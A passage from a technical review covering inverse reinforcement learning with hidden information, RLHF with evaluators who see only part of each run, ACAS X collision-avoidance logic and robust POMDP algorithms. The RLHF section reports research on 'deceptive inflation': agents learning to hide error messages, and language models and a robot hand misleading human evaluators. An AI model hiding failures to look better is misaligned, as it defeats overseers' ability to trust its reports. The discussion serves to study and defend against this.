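Benac and colleagues first tested the method on simulated navigation tasks, where they knew exactly what the learner was missing. The average correction was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact determined whether the expert turned left or right in the centre, 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two independent hidden facts determined them. The size of the correction therefore depended on the amount of hidden information, not the number of decisions it affected.

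They then used a simulator of brain-tumour treatment with 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy, and real records of 1,684 intensive-care admissions from the MIMIC-IV database. The intensive-care patients had low blood pressure, and each hour their clinicians chose fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. By hiding some of the variables, they showed how the results depended on what the learner could see.

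| Information available to the learner | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with corrections | Average correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour: all but one variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Tumour: time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Tumour: time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
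| Intensive care: time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In both settings, hiding useful variables made the corrections larger. Adding weakly predictive variables to the intensive-care data hardly changed them, which suggests that the method measures relevant information rather than the number of variables. The method also helps locate information gaps. When the learner could see only the month of tumour treatment, ordinary IRL did badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the algorithm made large corrections near those months.

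In intensive care, the algorithm fits each patient's correction to the same treatments that the correction then has to explain, and a new patient has no correction yet, so the 90% match does not show that the method can predict treatments that well. The remaining correction of 5.63 could come from important facts missing from the full records, but it could also come from clinicians who disagreed with one another or made mistakes. It is evidence of missing facts only if the clinicians were close to optimal, and even then it does not identify those facts.

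### The evaluator sees only part of what happened

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and the algorithm infers a reward from their choices. The usual model gives the probability that an evaluator prefers run s to run s′ as

P(s preferred to s′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(s) − G(s′))))

where G is the return, the total reward over a run. If evaluators see everything and choose in this way, enough comparisons determine G up to a constant, which does not affect the best policy.

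Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider evaluators who see only part of each run, such as a log file, and assume that an evaluator forms a belief about what happened and compares the expected returns under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the feedback as a judgement of what really happened, so it learns how good each run *looks* to the evaluator.

In their main example, an agent installs graphics software and can hide any error messages. In an invented case that shows the incentive to do so, installation succeeds half the time, and success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try. The evaluator therefore values such a log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

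| What the agent does | True average return | Average return as it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 0 | 2.7 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF would teach this agent to hide its errors unless the evaluator put the probability that an empty log meant a hidden failure above 5/6.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent looks better than it would under the best policy and the evaluator overestimates it more. The definition does not require intent to deceive. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the agent sacrifices real value so that the evaluator underestimates it less. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a suspicious evaluator assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent learns to produce a long, detailed log, although the evaluator would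 rather not read one.

They prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, these two faults cover every way RLHF can go wrong here. Any policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these faults when compared with any truly best policy that doesn't look best. An evaluator who knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly would avoid the problem on average. For instance, if they knew that the agent always hid its errors, they would treat every empty log as a failure.

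The examples are tiny and use simulated evaluators, but there is related evidence from people. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite experiments in which language models misled evaluators with limited time or expertise into overrating answers and programs. They also describe an early case in which a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball sometimes placed itself in front of it instead, and evaluators watching the video thought it had succeeded.

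The learner can try to correct for this by modelling the evaluator's beliefs, as the learner in the Tiger example should have done for the expert, but Lang and colleagues show that this can still leave part of the return undetermined. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two cases from the evaluator's choices. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, an average of 6 is consistent with values of 6 and 6, but also with 106 for hiding errors and −94 for leaving them visible. An agent that learned the second pair would have a strong incentive to hide errors, and even infinitely many comparisons could not rule that pair out.

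Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated settings where standard RLHF chose the wrong policy. The correction led to the best policy in three of them, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck because the feedback left the return ambiguous. The feedback in the detailed-log example leaves no such ambiguity.

When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. The size of these errors depends on how well the evaluator's beliefs separate different outcomes. If the evaluator can barely distinguish two outcomes, the proven limit on the error becomes very loose. The reward inferred in the onion example was similarly sensitive to the assumed camera error rate.

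People also do not form probabilities over every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore assume that an evaluator judges a few features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and adds up their values:

feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (value of feature)

If the designer knows that the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, the algorithm can credit grasping instead of hovering in front of the ball. Each observation gives one equation, so the algorithm can find every feature's value if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough between observations. But if an evaluator always believes that software works exactly when its log is tidy, the algorithm can learn only the combined value of the two from the feedback. To separate them, the designer would have to show the evaluator a tidy log from software the evaluator knew was broken.

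Nobody has a complete list of the features that people use, so Lang and Forré propose a richer model that can represent the evaluator's features and beliefs without matching them exactly. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model. Their work is theoretical, so it does not show whether such a model would capture what real evaluators believe. Lang and colleagues mention two more direct options, which are to pay for some evaluations made with full information or to let evaluators question the agent about what it did.

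### When more data does not help

If two explanations predict the same data, more data of the same kind cannot decide between them. Noise alone need not cause this problem. Lang and colleagues show that enough comparisons still determine the return if the noise blurs an evaluator's observations without erasing the differences between outcomes, and the evaluator reasons correctly about the noise.

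More data does not correct a false assumption about who knew what. If a learner wrongly assumes that the Tiger expert could see, more rounds only make it more certain that listening is worth +20. Correcting the assumption removes that error, provided the learner also has a record of what the expert heard. If the expert could see and never made mistakes, the learner could not infer the penalty for listening from any number of rounds. It would need a specification, or a few demonstrations from an expert who also had to rely on hearing.

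In the blood-pressure example, a million more records without blood pressure would only confirm the three-to-one ratio. Ten records that included it would be far more useful. If the doctors' choices had nothing to do with blood pressure, the chance of all ten matching it would be 0.625¹⁰, or less than 1%.

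## Aircraft collision avoidance optimised on a computer and flown with real sensors

Designers of airborne collision avoidance systems write the reward themselves rather than infer it from demonstrations. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which measures the range, bearing and altitude of nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend when one is about to come too close. TCAS projects each aircraft's path in a straight line and applies a large set of handwritten rules. Its intended successor, ACAS X, uses a table of numbers that a computer calculates from a probabilistic model and a list of penalties.

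The method came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Kochenderfer, Kuchar and colleagues (2009), in *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, wanted to generate avoidance algorithms automatically, so engineers would not have to handcraft one for every combination of sensor and aircraft. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, proposed the approach that became ACAS X. They assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always respond in exactly five seconds, but later work relaxed both assumptions.

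### From a model to a table

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) starts with two aircraft flying straight at each other. The state consists of their difference in altitude, their two vertical speeds, the time until they meet, and the current advisory with the seconds left until the pilot acts on it. When no advisory is in force, both aircraft accelerate up or down at random. The logic has to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

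A near-collision costs 1, a first alert 0.01, a reversed advisory 0.01 and a strengthened one 0.009. Each second without an alert earns back 0.0001. The program works backwards from the moment the aircraft meet, when the cost is 1 if they are within 100 feet vertically and 0 otherwise. With k seconds left, the expected cost of action a is

Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × min Jₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

where C is the immediate cost, the sum runs over the next states s′, and the minimum is over the next action a′. Filling in the table for 8.7 million states takes less than a minute. In flight, the system looks up the current state once a second and picks the cheapest action. At one point in a simulated encounter, descending had an expected cost of 0.012, staying silent 0.013 and climbing 0.020, so the system told the pilot to descend.

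In a million simulated head-on encounters, this logic allowed 3 near-collisions, compared with 169 for TCAS, and gave about 30% fewer alerts. The simulation used the same model of aircraft motion as the optimisation, which favours the new logic. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos present the result as a stress test, not an estimate of performance in real airspace.

Unlike TCAS, the optimised logic also delays its alert when two aircraft are at almost the same altitude and still far apart, waiting until it becomes clearer which will end up higher. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

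### Choosing the costs

An alert cost of 0.01 means, roughly, that an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose their costs "somewhat arbitrarily". For ACAS X, a team of experts tuned the costs over fifteen months (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*).

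The first of the nine versions reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. Each reversal presumably had the lowest total penalty when it was issued, because no penalty accounted for the confusion that repeated contradictory orders would cause the crew. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite.

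By the ninth version, ACAS X reversed its advisories about a third as often as TCAS and gave at most half as many alerts. Its risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it, was 1.5%, compared with 3.6% for TCAS.

Tuning the costs works less well when the model leaves something out. An earlier version gave 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because its model did not include such approaches. The programme therefore developed a separate variant, ACAS Xo, for such procedures.

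### Four sensors

An unmanned aircraft may carry a sensor much worse than an airliner's. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2010) compared four sensors in 15,000 simulated encounters. They solved an MDP for a perfect sensor and POMDPs for a radar and an infrared camera, which see only 15 degrees above and below the nose. For the TCAS sensor, they tried both a POMDP and the same MDP with a simple filter to smooth the readings. They also tested a crude rule that makes the aircraft dive whenever the sensor detects an intruder above and climb whenever it detects one below.

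| Sensor and method | Risk ratio | Average vertical speed (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No avoidance system | 1 | 4.3 |
| Perfect, MDP | 0.0007 | 14.2 |
| TCAS sensor, MDP with filter | 0.0009 | 13.2 |
| TCAS sensor, POMDP | 0.0028 | 14.1 |
| Radar, POMDP | 0.063 | 23.6 |
| Radar, crude rule | 0.051 | 19.2 |
| Infrared, POMDP | 0.035 | 28.6 |
| Infrared, crude rule | 0.047 | 19.5 |

The MDP did better than the POMDP with the TCAS sensor even though only the POMDP modelled the noise. One reason is that the noise hardly matters here. The sensor's bearing is typically off by 10 degrees, but the aircraft escapes by climbing or descending, which requires only range and altitude, and the sensor measures both well. The other reason is that Temizer and colleagues halved the POMDP's number of states and cut its choice of accelerations from 17 to 3, because with the MDP's full set of states and actions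 the solver took days to produce even a first rough policy. They concluded that an MDP is the right choice for the TCAS sensor.

With the narrow-view sensors, the radar POMDP was worse than the crude rule on both measures, while the infrared POMDP was safer but manoeuvred more. The extra manoeuvring came partly from pitching the aircraft repeatedly up and down at the start of an encounter, which swept the camera's field of view across more of the sky. This search emerged without being programmed, because a POMDP scores actions partly by what they may let the aircraft see.

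All the optimised policies in the table used the same small penalty for vertical speed. That penalty can matter more than the sensor. With a perfect sensor, increasing it from 0.1 to 30 raised the risk ratio from 0.0007 to 0.43.

### Averaging over the belief

ACAS X needs a table far too large for an exact POMDP solution, so its designers used an approximation called QMDP. It solves the fully observed problem to obtain a value Q(s, a) for every state and action, then chooses the action that maximises

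Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

where b is the current belief. In the collision-avoidance table Q is simply −J, so this means choosing the lowest average cost. Holland and colleagues describe how ACAS X stores its belief as a set of weighted samples, each a possible combination of positions and velocities. The system looks up every sample in the table and averages the results.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that an intruder will pass safely and a 10% chance that it is on a collision course. The penalty for staying silent is 0 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, while the penalty for an alert is 0.01 in the first and 0.02 in the second. The average penalty is 0.03 for silence and 0.011 for an alert, so QMDP gives the alert, whereas a system based only on the more likely case would stay silent.

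QMDP's weakness is that it computes each Q-value as if the agent will know the state exactly from the next step onwards. In the Tiger problem, this happens to do no harm. When the two doors are equally likely, opening one is worth −45 on average and listening is worth −1, plus the same future value for both, so QMDP listens. It opens a door once its belief reaches 0.9, which takes two more growls from one side than the other, as in the optimal policy. If a third action is added, waiting in silence with a reward of 0, QMDP chooses it over listening because it treats the tiger's position as known at the next step either way. Waiting gives the agent no information about the tiger, so it waits forever.

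Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected QMDP to work well for airliners because the choice of advisory has little effect on how much information the system gets. The TCAS sensor takes its measurements whether the aircraft climbs or descends. With the infrared camera, though, QMDP would not favour pitching the aircraft up and down, because the manoeuvre is penalised and QMDP assigns no value to the information it brings.

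The same assumption can also make QMDP wait too long. If an intruder is equally likely to pass above or below, the right manoeuvre might cost 0.01, the wrong one 0.5 and waiting 0.05 in either case. Each manoeuvre then has an average cost of 0.255, so QMDP waits. This is sensible if the next measurement shows which way the intruder will pass. If it doesn't, QMDP makes the same optimistic calculation a second later. The cost of waiting rises as the aircraft converge, so QMDP does eventually issue an alert, but it may do so later than it should.

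Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested the effect of sensor noise by simulating encounters based on nine months of US radar data. Replacing a perfect sensor with a realistic one raised near-collisions with the new logic from 61 to 70 per million encounters. With TCAS they fell from 154 to 143, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly chance. The new logic's alerts rose more clearly, from 12% to 20% of encounters, while TCAS alerted in about half. In a harder test made up mostly of head-on encounters, noise raised the new logic's near-collisions from 1 to 29 per million, compared with 75 for TCAS. The new logic used bearings to predict whether the aircraft would meet, so large bearing errors could hide a real threat. A version that used only range and closing speed had 8 near-collisions per million with the noisy sensor, but gave alerts in 90% of encounters instead of 75%.

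Apart from rounding altitudes to 25 feet, these tests included only random errors around the true value, not biases. To save computing time, the logic replaced its belief about the intruder's altitude with a single best estimate. An altimeter with a constant bias would make that estimate wrong for the whole encounter. In Temizer and colleagues' sensor model, such a bias exceeds 100 feet, the vertical limit for a near-collision, in about 8% of encounters.

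### Pilots who respond late or not at all

TCAS and ACAS X give instructions to the pilot, who moves the airliner's controls, so late or missing responses are a form of actuation noise. The simplest model assumes that the pilot starts to manoeuvre exactly five seconds after the first advisory. Logic optimised for this pilot never gives a first alert in the last five seconds before a collision, because the alert would incur a penalty of 0.01 without preventing the collision in the model. But a real pilot might react in two seconds and avoid the collision.

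*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) replaced the fixed delay with a random one. Each second, a pilot who has not yet responded to the first advisory does so with probability 1/6. The average delay is still five seconds, but a third of pilots take longer. When the advisory changes, the probability is 1/4 per second. In one version of the model, the pilot follows no advisory until responding to the new one. In the other, a pilot who was following the old advisory may keep following it, which is more dangerous if the new one reverses it.

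The system cannot directly observe whether the pilot is complying, so it also keeps a belief about compliance and updates it from the aircraft's vertical speed. QMDP then averages over the possible pilot responses.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested each logic with each kind of pilot in half a million encounters. The figures are near-collisions per million.

| Pilot in the simulation | Logic for fixed delay | Logic for random delay | Logic for random delay, old advisory may persist | TCAS |
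|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 58 | 59 | 73 | 113 |
| Random delay | 140 | 72 | 79 | 269 |
| Random delay, old advisory may persist | 93 | 65 | 67 | 206 |

The logic designed for a fixed delay had 142% more near-collisions when the delay was random. The logic designed for a random delay did about as well as the other logic even when the delay was fixed. It issued alerts in slightly more encounters, 12.9% instead of 11.5%.

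Both random-delay models give the pilot an independent chance of complying each second, so the chance of a pilot ignoring a first advisory for more than 30 seconds is only about 0.4%. But a pilot who has decided to obey someone else will ignore it the whole time, as happened over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended because an air traffic controller had told them to, and the aircraft collided. Reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, and engineers later modified TCAS for this situation. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledge that neither random-delay model includes a pilot who manoeuvres against the first advisory.

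### When the model is wrong

An optimised table might perform badly if real aircraft move differently from the modelled ones. *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) examined this risk, and Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos give detailed results for two kinds of error.

The first modelling error tested was a wrong parameter. The logic was optimised for random vertical accelerations with a standard deviation of 8 ft/s², then tested with true values from 0 to 15 ft/s². It alerted least often when the assumed value was correct, but it had fewer near-collisions than TCAS at every value tested.

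The second is a model with the wrong structure. They tested the head-on logic in the three-dimensional encounters derived from radar data, where aircraft turn and change speed in ways the logic's model does not include. The logic had about a thirteenth as many near-collisions as TCAS, with almost the same number of alerts.

They also tried robust dynamic programming, which assumes at every step that the worst of several models is true. Using three levels of acceleration noise cut near-collisions by a further two-thirds, and the share of encounters with an alert rose from 93% to 96%. Raising the alert cost tenfold brought that share down to 83%, but near-collisions became ten times as common, though they were still only a quarter of the TCAS figure. (Collision avoidance has since become a benchmark for methods that apply the same worst-case idea to a sensor's error rates.)

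All of these robustness tests assumed perfect sensing and a fixed pilot delay. In a real system, the models of the traffic, the sensor and the pilot can all be wrong at once.

Testing has to rely on simulation because real collisions are so rare. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate for jet transports at one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours. But simulated results depend on how the pilots and sensors are modelled. Holland and colleagues used standard models of both to obtain the 1.5% risk ratio, and the table above shows that changing only the pilot model can more than double the number of near-collisions. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, argues that validation studies have taken only limited account of sensor errors and variation between pilots, and proposes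 simulations that vary both much more widely.

RTCA, the US body that writes standards for aircraft electronics, published a standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2018 and one for the drone version, ACAS Xu, in 2020. These standards give manufacturers a basis for certifying equipment but do not require airlines to replace TCAS.

### What proofs about the neural networks cover

ACAS Xu can also tell an aircraft to turn, and its table is much larger. Researchers therefore built a prototype in which 45 small neural networks approximate the table. Each network takes the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the two aircraft and scores every possible advisory, and the lowest score is best. In 2017, a verification program called Reluplex proved that some of these networks have certain desirable properties and found inputs for which other properties fail. One proven property is that,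 within a given range of distances and speeds, "clear of conflict" never gets the best score when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

Such a proof covers every input in the range, including those that were never simulated. It applies to the numbers that enter the network, so it describes the real encounter only if those numbers are exact. If the errors have a known limit, the proof still covers a smaller range of real situations. For example, a proof for all measured distances from 2,000 to 10,000 feet covers true distances from 2,150 to 9,850 feet if the error never exceeds 150 feet. With the TCAS sensor's typical range error of 50 feet, about one reading in 370 would exceed that limit. Bearing error is a bigger problem, because the same margin of three standard deviations would be 30 degrees on each side, and a proof about intruders straight ahead would then cover no true bearings.

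Averaging over a belief causes a different problem. In the earlier example, the right manoeuvre costs 0.01, the wrong one 0.5 and waiting 0.05. If waiting stands for "clear of conflict", that advisory is not the best choice in either possible state, yet it has the lowest average cost. A network could therefore have the proven property for every input while a system that averages the network's scores over several samples still announces "clear of conflict". A proof that one particular advisory is always best does carry over to the average, as long as every sample lies within the proven range.

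## Computing policies when the sensor's error rates are themselves uncertain

The robust collision-avoidance logic allowed for uncertainty about how aircraft move, but its tests assumed perfect sensing. Designers are usually unsure of a sensor's error rates too, because they estimate them from a limited number of trials. For example, if the Tiger agent hears correctly in 200 of 250 test listens, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 75% to 85%, but an ordinary POMDP requires a single value.

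A robust POMDP accepts the whole range. It replaces the single model with an uncertainty set 𝒰, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the fully observable case, describes as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. The robust policy is the one with the best worst case:

π* = argmax_π min_{M ∈ 𝒰} J(π, M)

Here J(π, M) is the expected return of policy π in model M. If the true model is in the set, the policy's expected return is at least the minimum. This guarantee does not apply if the agent's true accuracy is 70%.

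### Tiger with uncertain hearing

With 85% accuracy, opening the door that sounds safe after two agreeing listens is worth +6.7, not counting the penalty for listening. With 75% accuracy, two agreeing listens raise the belief that this door is safe only to 0.90, and opening it is worth −1.0. A third agreeing listen raises the belief to 0.96 and the value of opening the door to +6.1. An agent that may have only 75% accuracy should therefore listen longer before opening a door.

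How much longer depends on the penalty for listening. The table gives the average undiscounted return, including that penalty, for a game that ends when the agent opens a door.

| Lead at which the agent opens a door | 85% accuracy | 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4.0 | −4.2 |
| 3 | +5.2 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +4.2 | +0.9 |
| 5 | +2.8 | −0.4 |

Every rule does worse at 75% than at 85%, so the robust choice is the rule that does best at 75%, which is to wait for a lead of four. This rule needs a counter with nine settings, compared with five for a lead of two. A rule that also considered how often the listens had disagreed might do slightly better.

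Tiger is unusually easy because the worst accuracy is the same for every rule. In a larger problem, the worst case can depend on the policy. For example, a pilot who responds quickly makes good advice more effective but bad advice harder to reverse. A policy that often reverses its advisories might do worst with the quickest pilots, while one that never reverses them does worst with the slowest. The designer then cannot plan only for the slowest pilot, and needs an algorithm that searches for the policy and its worst case together.

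### How much freedom nature has

Researchers often describe the worst case as a game against an opponent called nature, who picks probabilities from the uncertainty set to make the agent do as badly as possible. The solution depends on the rules of this game.

A common kind of uncertainty set gives each probability a lower and an upper limit. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes, worth 10, 4 and 0, with probabilities in the ranges 0.6 to 0.8, 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.05 to 0.2. The worst-case distribution starts from the lower limits, which add up to 0.75, and assigns the remaining 0.25 to the worst outcomes first. The worst outcome rises to its limit of 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 raises the middle one to 0.2. The action is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.8. The same method covers sensors if the state includes the latest reading, because the sensor's accuracy then becomes a transition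 probability.

Most algorithms also assume (s, a)-rectangularity, which means that nature chooses separately for each state and action. In a robust MDP, this allows a program to find the worst case one state at a time:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ min_P Σ P(s′) V(s′)]

The minimum is over the distributions P allowed for that state and action. A drawback of rectangularity is that the worst case can combine errors that never occur together. Suppose a robot's camera mount may have twisted slightly to the left or to the right. A leftward twist cuts the robot's chance of getting through the first corridor from 95% to 80%, and a rightward twist does the same in the second. The mount can be twisted only one way, so the robot gets through both corridors with probability 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. Under rectangularity, the worst case has the mount twisted left in the first corridor and right in the second,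 which lowers the probability to 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.

Another rule determines whether nature must stick to its choice of probabilities. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability. Wind also pushes it off course, but with a probability that changes from moment to moment. There are cases in between, such as a city that moves its drone monitors around for a while and then leaves them in place.

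In a rectangular robust MDP with discounted rewards, the best guaranteed return is the same whether the probabilities are fixed or changing. The agent can act optimally without memory, so nature gains nothing by changing them. In a POMDP the agent needs memory, and nature can exploit what has happened so far. Bovy and colleagues construct a small example in which the best guaranteed return is 66⅔ if nature must choose the probabilities once and 65½ if it may choose again at every step.

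The gap can matter more over many rounds. Suppose the Tiger agent sees what is behind each door it opens, so it can check its earlier listens. If its listening accuracy is fixed at either 75% or 85%, then after 100 listens it can identify the correct figure about 90% of the time and adjust its rule. If the accuracy may change at any moment, the results of earlier listens are no evidence of how accurate the next one will be.

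It can also matter who moves first. In another of Bovy and colleagues' examples, the agent can guarantee 150 if nature chooses before seeing the agent's action, but only 30 if nature chooses afterwards. In the first case, the agent can protect itself by picking an action at random. When Bovy and colleagues sorted six earlier methods by these rules, four allowed changing probabilities and two assumed fixed ones. One of the four came from a paper that defined the problem with a fixed model but solved it with an algorithm for a changing one.

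### Convex optimisation without memory

Suilen, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization*, look for a policy σ(a | o) that responds only to the latest observation. Let p(s) be the probability of success that the policy guarantees from state s. For every state outside the target, and every P in the uncertainty set, it has to satisfy

p(s) ≤ Σₐ σ(a | o) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) p(s′)

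where o is the observation in state s. There are infinitely many possible P, so this is an infinite list of constraints. But the right-hand side is linear in P, and the distributions allowed by the intervals form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The worst case is therefore always at a corner, and the program needs to check only those.

The constraint also multiplies two unknowns, σ and p, which makes the problem nonconvex. The program rewrites each product using the identity

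yz = ½(y + z)² − ½(y² + z²)

The problem combines a convex term and a concave term. The method replaces the term that makes the problem nonconvex with a linear approximation around the latest solution, solves the resulting convex problem and repeats. After each round, it computes the policy's exact worst case and stops as soon as the policy meets the specification.

Suilen and colleagues tested this on a collision-avoidance model with 175,861 states. The table shows how many seconds the solver took to find a policy that avoids a collision for 40 seconds with the required probability.

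| Required probability | Sensor right 95% of the time | Sensor right 90–95% | Sensor right 75–95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 40 | 107 |
| 0.93 | 137 | 637 | 1,314 |
| 0.95 | 274 | 1,476 | none in an hour |
| 0.97 | 340 | none in an hour | none in an hour |

The method finds only local optima, so an empty result does not prove that no suitable policy exists. Widening the intervals allows for a worse sensor but never a better one, which is part of the reason the task gets harder.

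A policy without memory would be useless in Tiger. It can't count the sounds so far, so whenever it opens a door it relies on a single sound, and at 75% accuracy the expected reward for doing so is −17.5.

### Finite-state controllers

Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*, add memory by including the controller's memory state in the model's state. A memoryless policy for this larger model is a finite-state controller for the original one. Adding memory can make the model much larger; giving a spacecraft's controller five memory states increased the model from 36,048 states to 349,480.

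Listing every corner of every polytope would be too slow at that scale, because the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Cubuktepe and colleagues use duality instead. The worst-case probabilities in a given state are the solution of a small linear program, and every linear program has a dual, whose solutions limit how bad the worst case can be. The algorithm adds the dual's variables to its own problem and searches for the best limit directly. It handles the products of unknowns with a series of linear approximations, as in the task-guided method for inferring rewards. It also computes the exact worst case at every step, so approximation errors cannot produce a false guarantee.

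In an example from Cubuktepe and colleagues, a spacecraft circles the Earth on one of 36 paths and has to avoid other objects. Staying on a path uses no fuel, but switching to a nearby one does, and the switch can fail. They assumed only that the probabilities of switching correctly and of locating the objects correctly were between 50% and 95%. The controller with five memory states switched paths 4 times and took an average of 188 steps to complete an orbit, while the one without memory switched 17 times and took 375. Under policies computed for fixed probabilities, the probability of a close encounter rose by up to 60 percentage points when the switching and sensing probabilities could vary within the intervals. Computing the robust policies took about ten times as long.

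Cubuktepe and colleagues also tried an aircraft model with 476,009 states, in which the pilot responds with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. They used three intervals for the probability that the intruder accelerates in a particular direction, which were 0.2 to 0.8, 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.4 to 0.6. They list the guaranteed probabilities of finishing safely as 0.997, 0.976 and 0.76, from the widest interval to the narrowest. That order is presumably reversed, because widening the interval cannot improve the worst case. A policy designed for the narrowest interval guaranteed only 0.55 under the widest. If the order is reversed, planning for the widest interval raised that to 0.76.

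### Searching a family of models for the worst one

Sometimes the agent is uncertain which of several distinct situations it is in. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that must get past a rock in one of three places. The robot can't see its own position, but it can tell whether the rock is in its current row, and wind sometimes blows it south. A controller designed for one rock location hits the rock an average of at least once when the rock is in one of the other two. A robust controller with only two memory states moves up at least twice to allow for the wind, and has at most about a 2% chance of hitting the rock, wherever the rock is.

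Their algorithm, RFPG, alternates between two steps:

1. Find the model in which the current controller does worst. A verification tool called PAYNT merges the transitions that many models have in common, so it does not have to evaluate the models one by one.
2. Adjust the controller's probabilities to improve its return in that model. After ten small adjustments, go back to the first step.

Improving the controller on the worst model can make it perform worse on another, so progress is uneven, and RFPG keeps the best controller it has found. That controller may not be the best possible, but RFPG computes its worst-case value over the whole family of models exactly.

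Galesloot and colleagues tested families of 81 to about 131,000 models and gave each method an hour. The competing methods could not handle the full families, so they trained on ten sampled models instead. On the largest family, the best of them reached 64% of the worst-case value that RFPG achieved using the full family, while RFPG trained on the same ten models reached 91%. Engineers who train robots in simulation often choose a model at random for each round of adjustments. This worked almost as well as finding the worst model when the family had 140 models, but much less well in the largest family.

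Considering fewer models sometimes worked better. In one family of 1,600, RFPG did 23% better when it trained on only ten, perhaps because searching the whole family left less time to improve the controller. Galesloot also notes in *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (Robohub, 2025) that all the tests were simulations with a finite number of states, whereas real robots move continuously.

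### Which questions an algorithm can settle

All three methods may fail to find a policy even when one exists. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, show which questions about robust POMDPs some algorithm can always answer. They assume rectangular uncertainty sets with flat sides, and let nature change the probabilities at every step.

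To convert a robust POMDP into a game, Latha and colleagues treat nature as a second player. The agent picks an action, and the second player picks a corner of the polytope for that action. The second player can produce any distribution in the polytope by choosing corners at random. Converting a game into a robust POMDP is harder, because a player in a game may observe something after the agent's move and before their own, which nature cannot do. Latha and colleagues solve this by adding a state in which the agent has only one useful action, so that nature can make its observation there before choosing. The two problems are therefore equivalent, and known results about games also apply to robust POMDPs.

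The table shows which questions are decidable. It assumes that the agent has limited observations but nature sees everything.

| Can some policy guarantee the task… | Always avoid a bad state | Reach a goal | Visit a goal again and again | Any LTL formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on every possible run? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| with probability 1? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| with probability as close to 1 as desired? | yes | no | no | no |
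| with at least a given probability? | no | no | no | no |

Even the decidable questions can take time exponential in the size of the model. If nature also has only partial observations, nobody knows whether the probability-1 questions about reaching a goal and returning to it are decidable. When both the agent and nature observe everything, as in a robust MDP, every question in the table is decidable.

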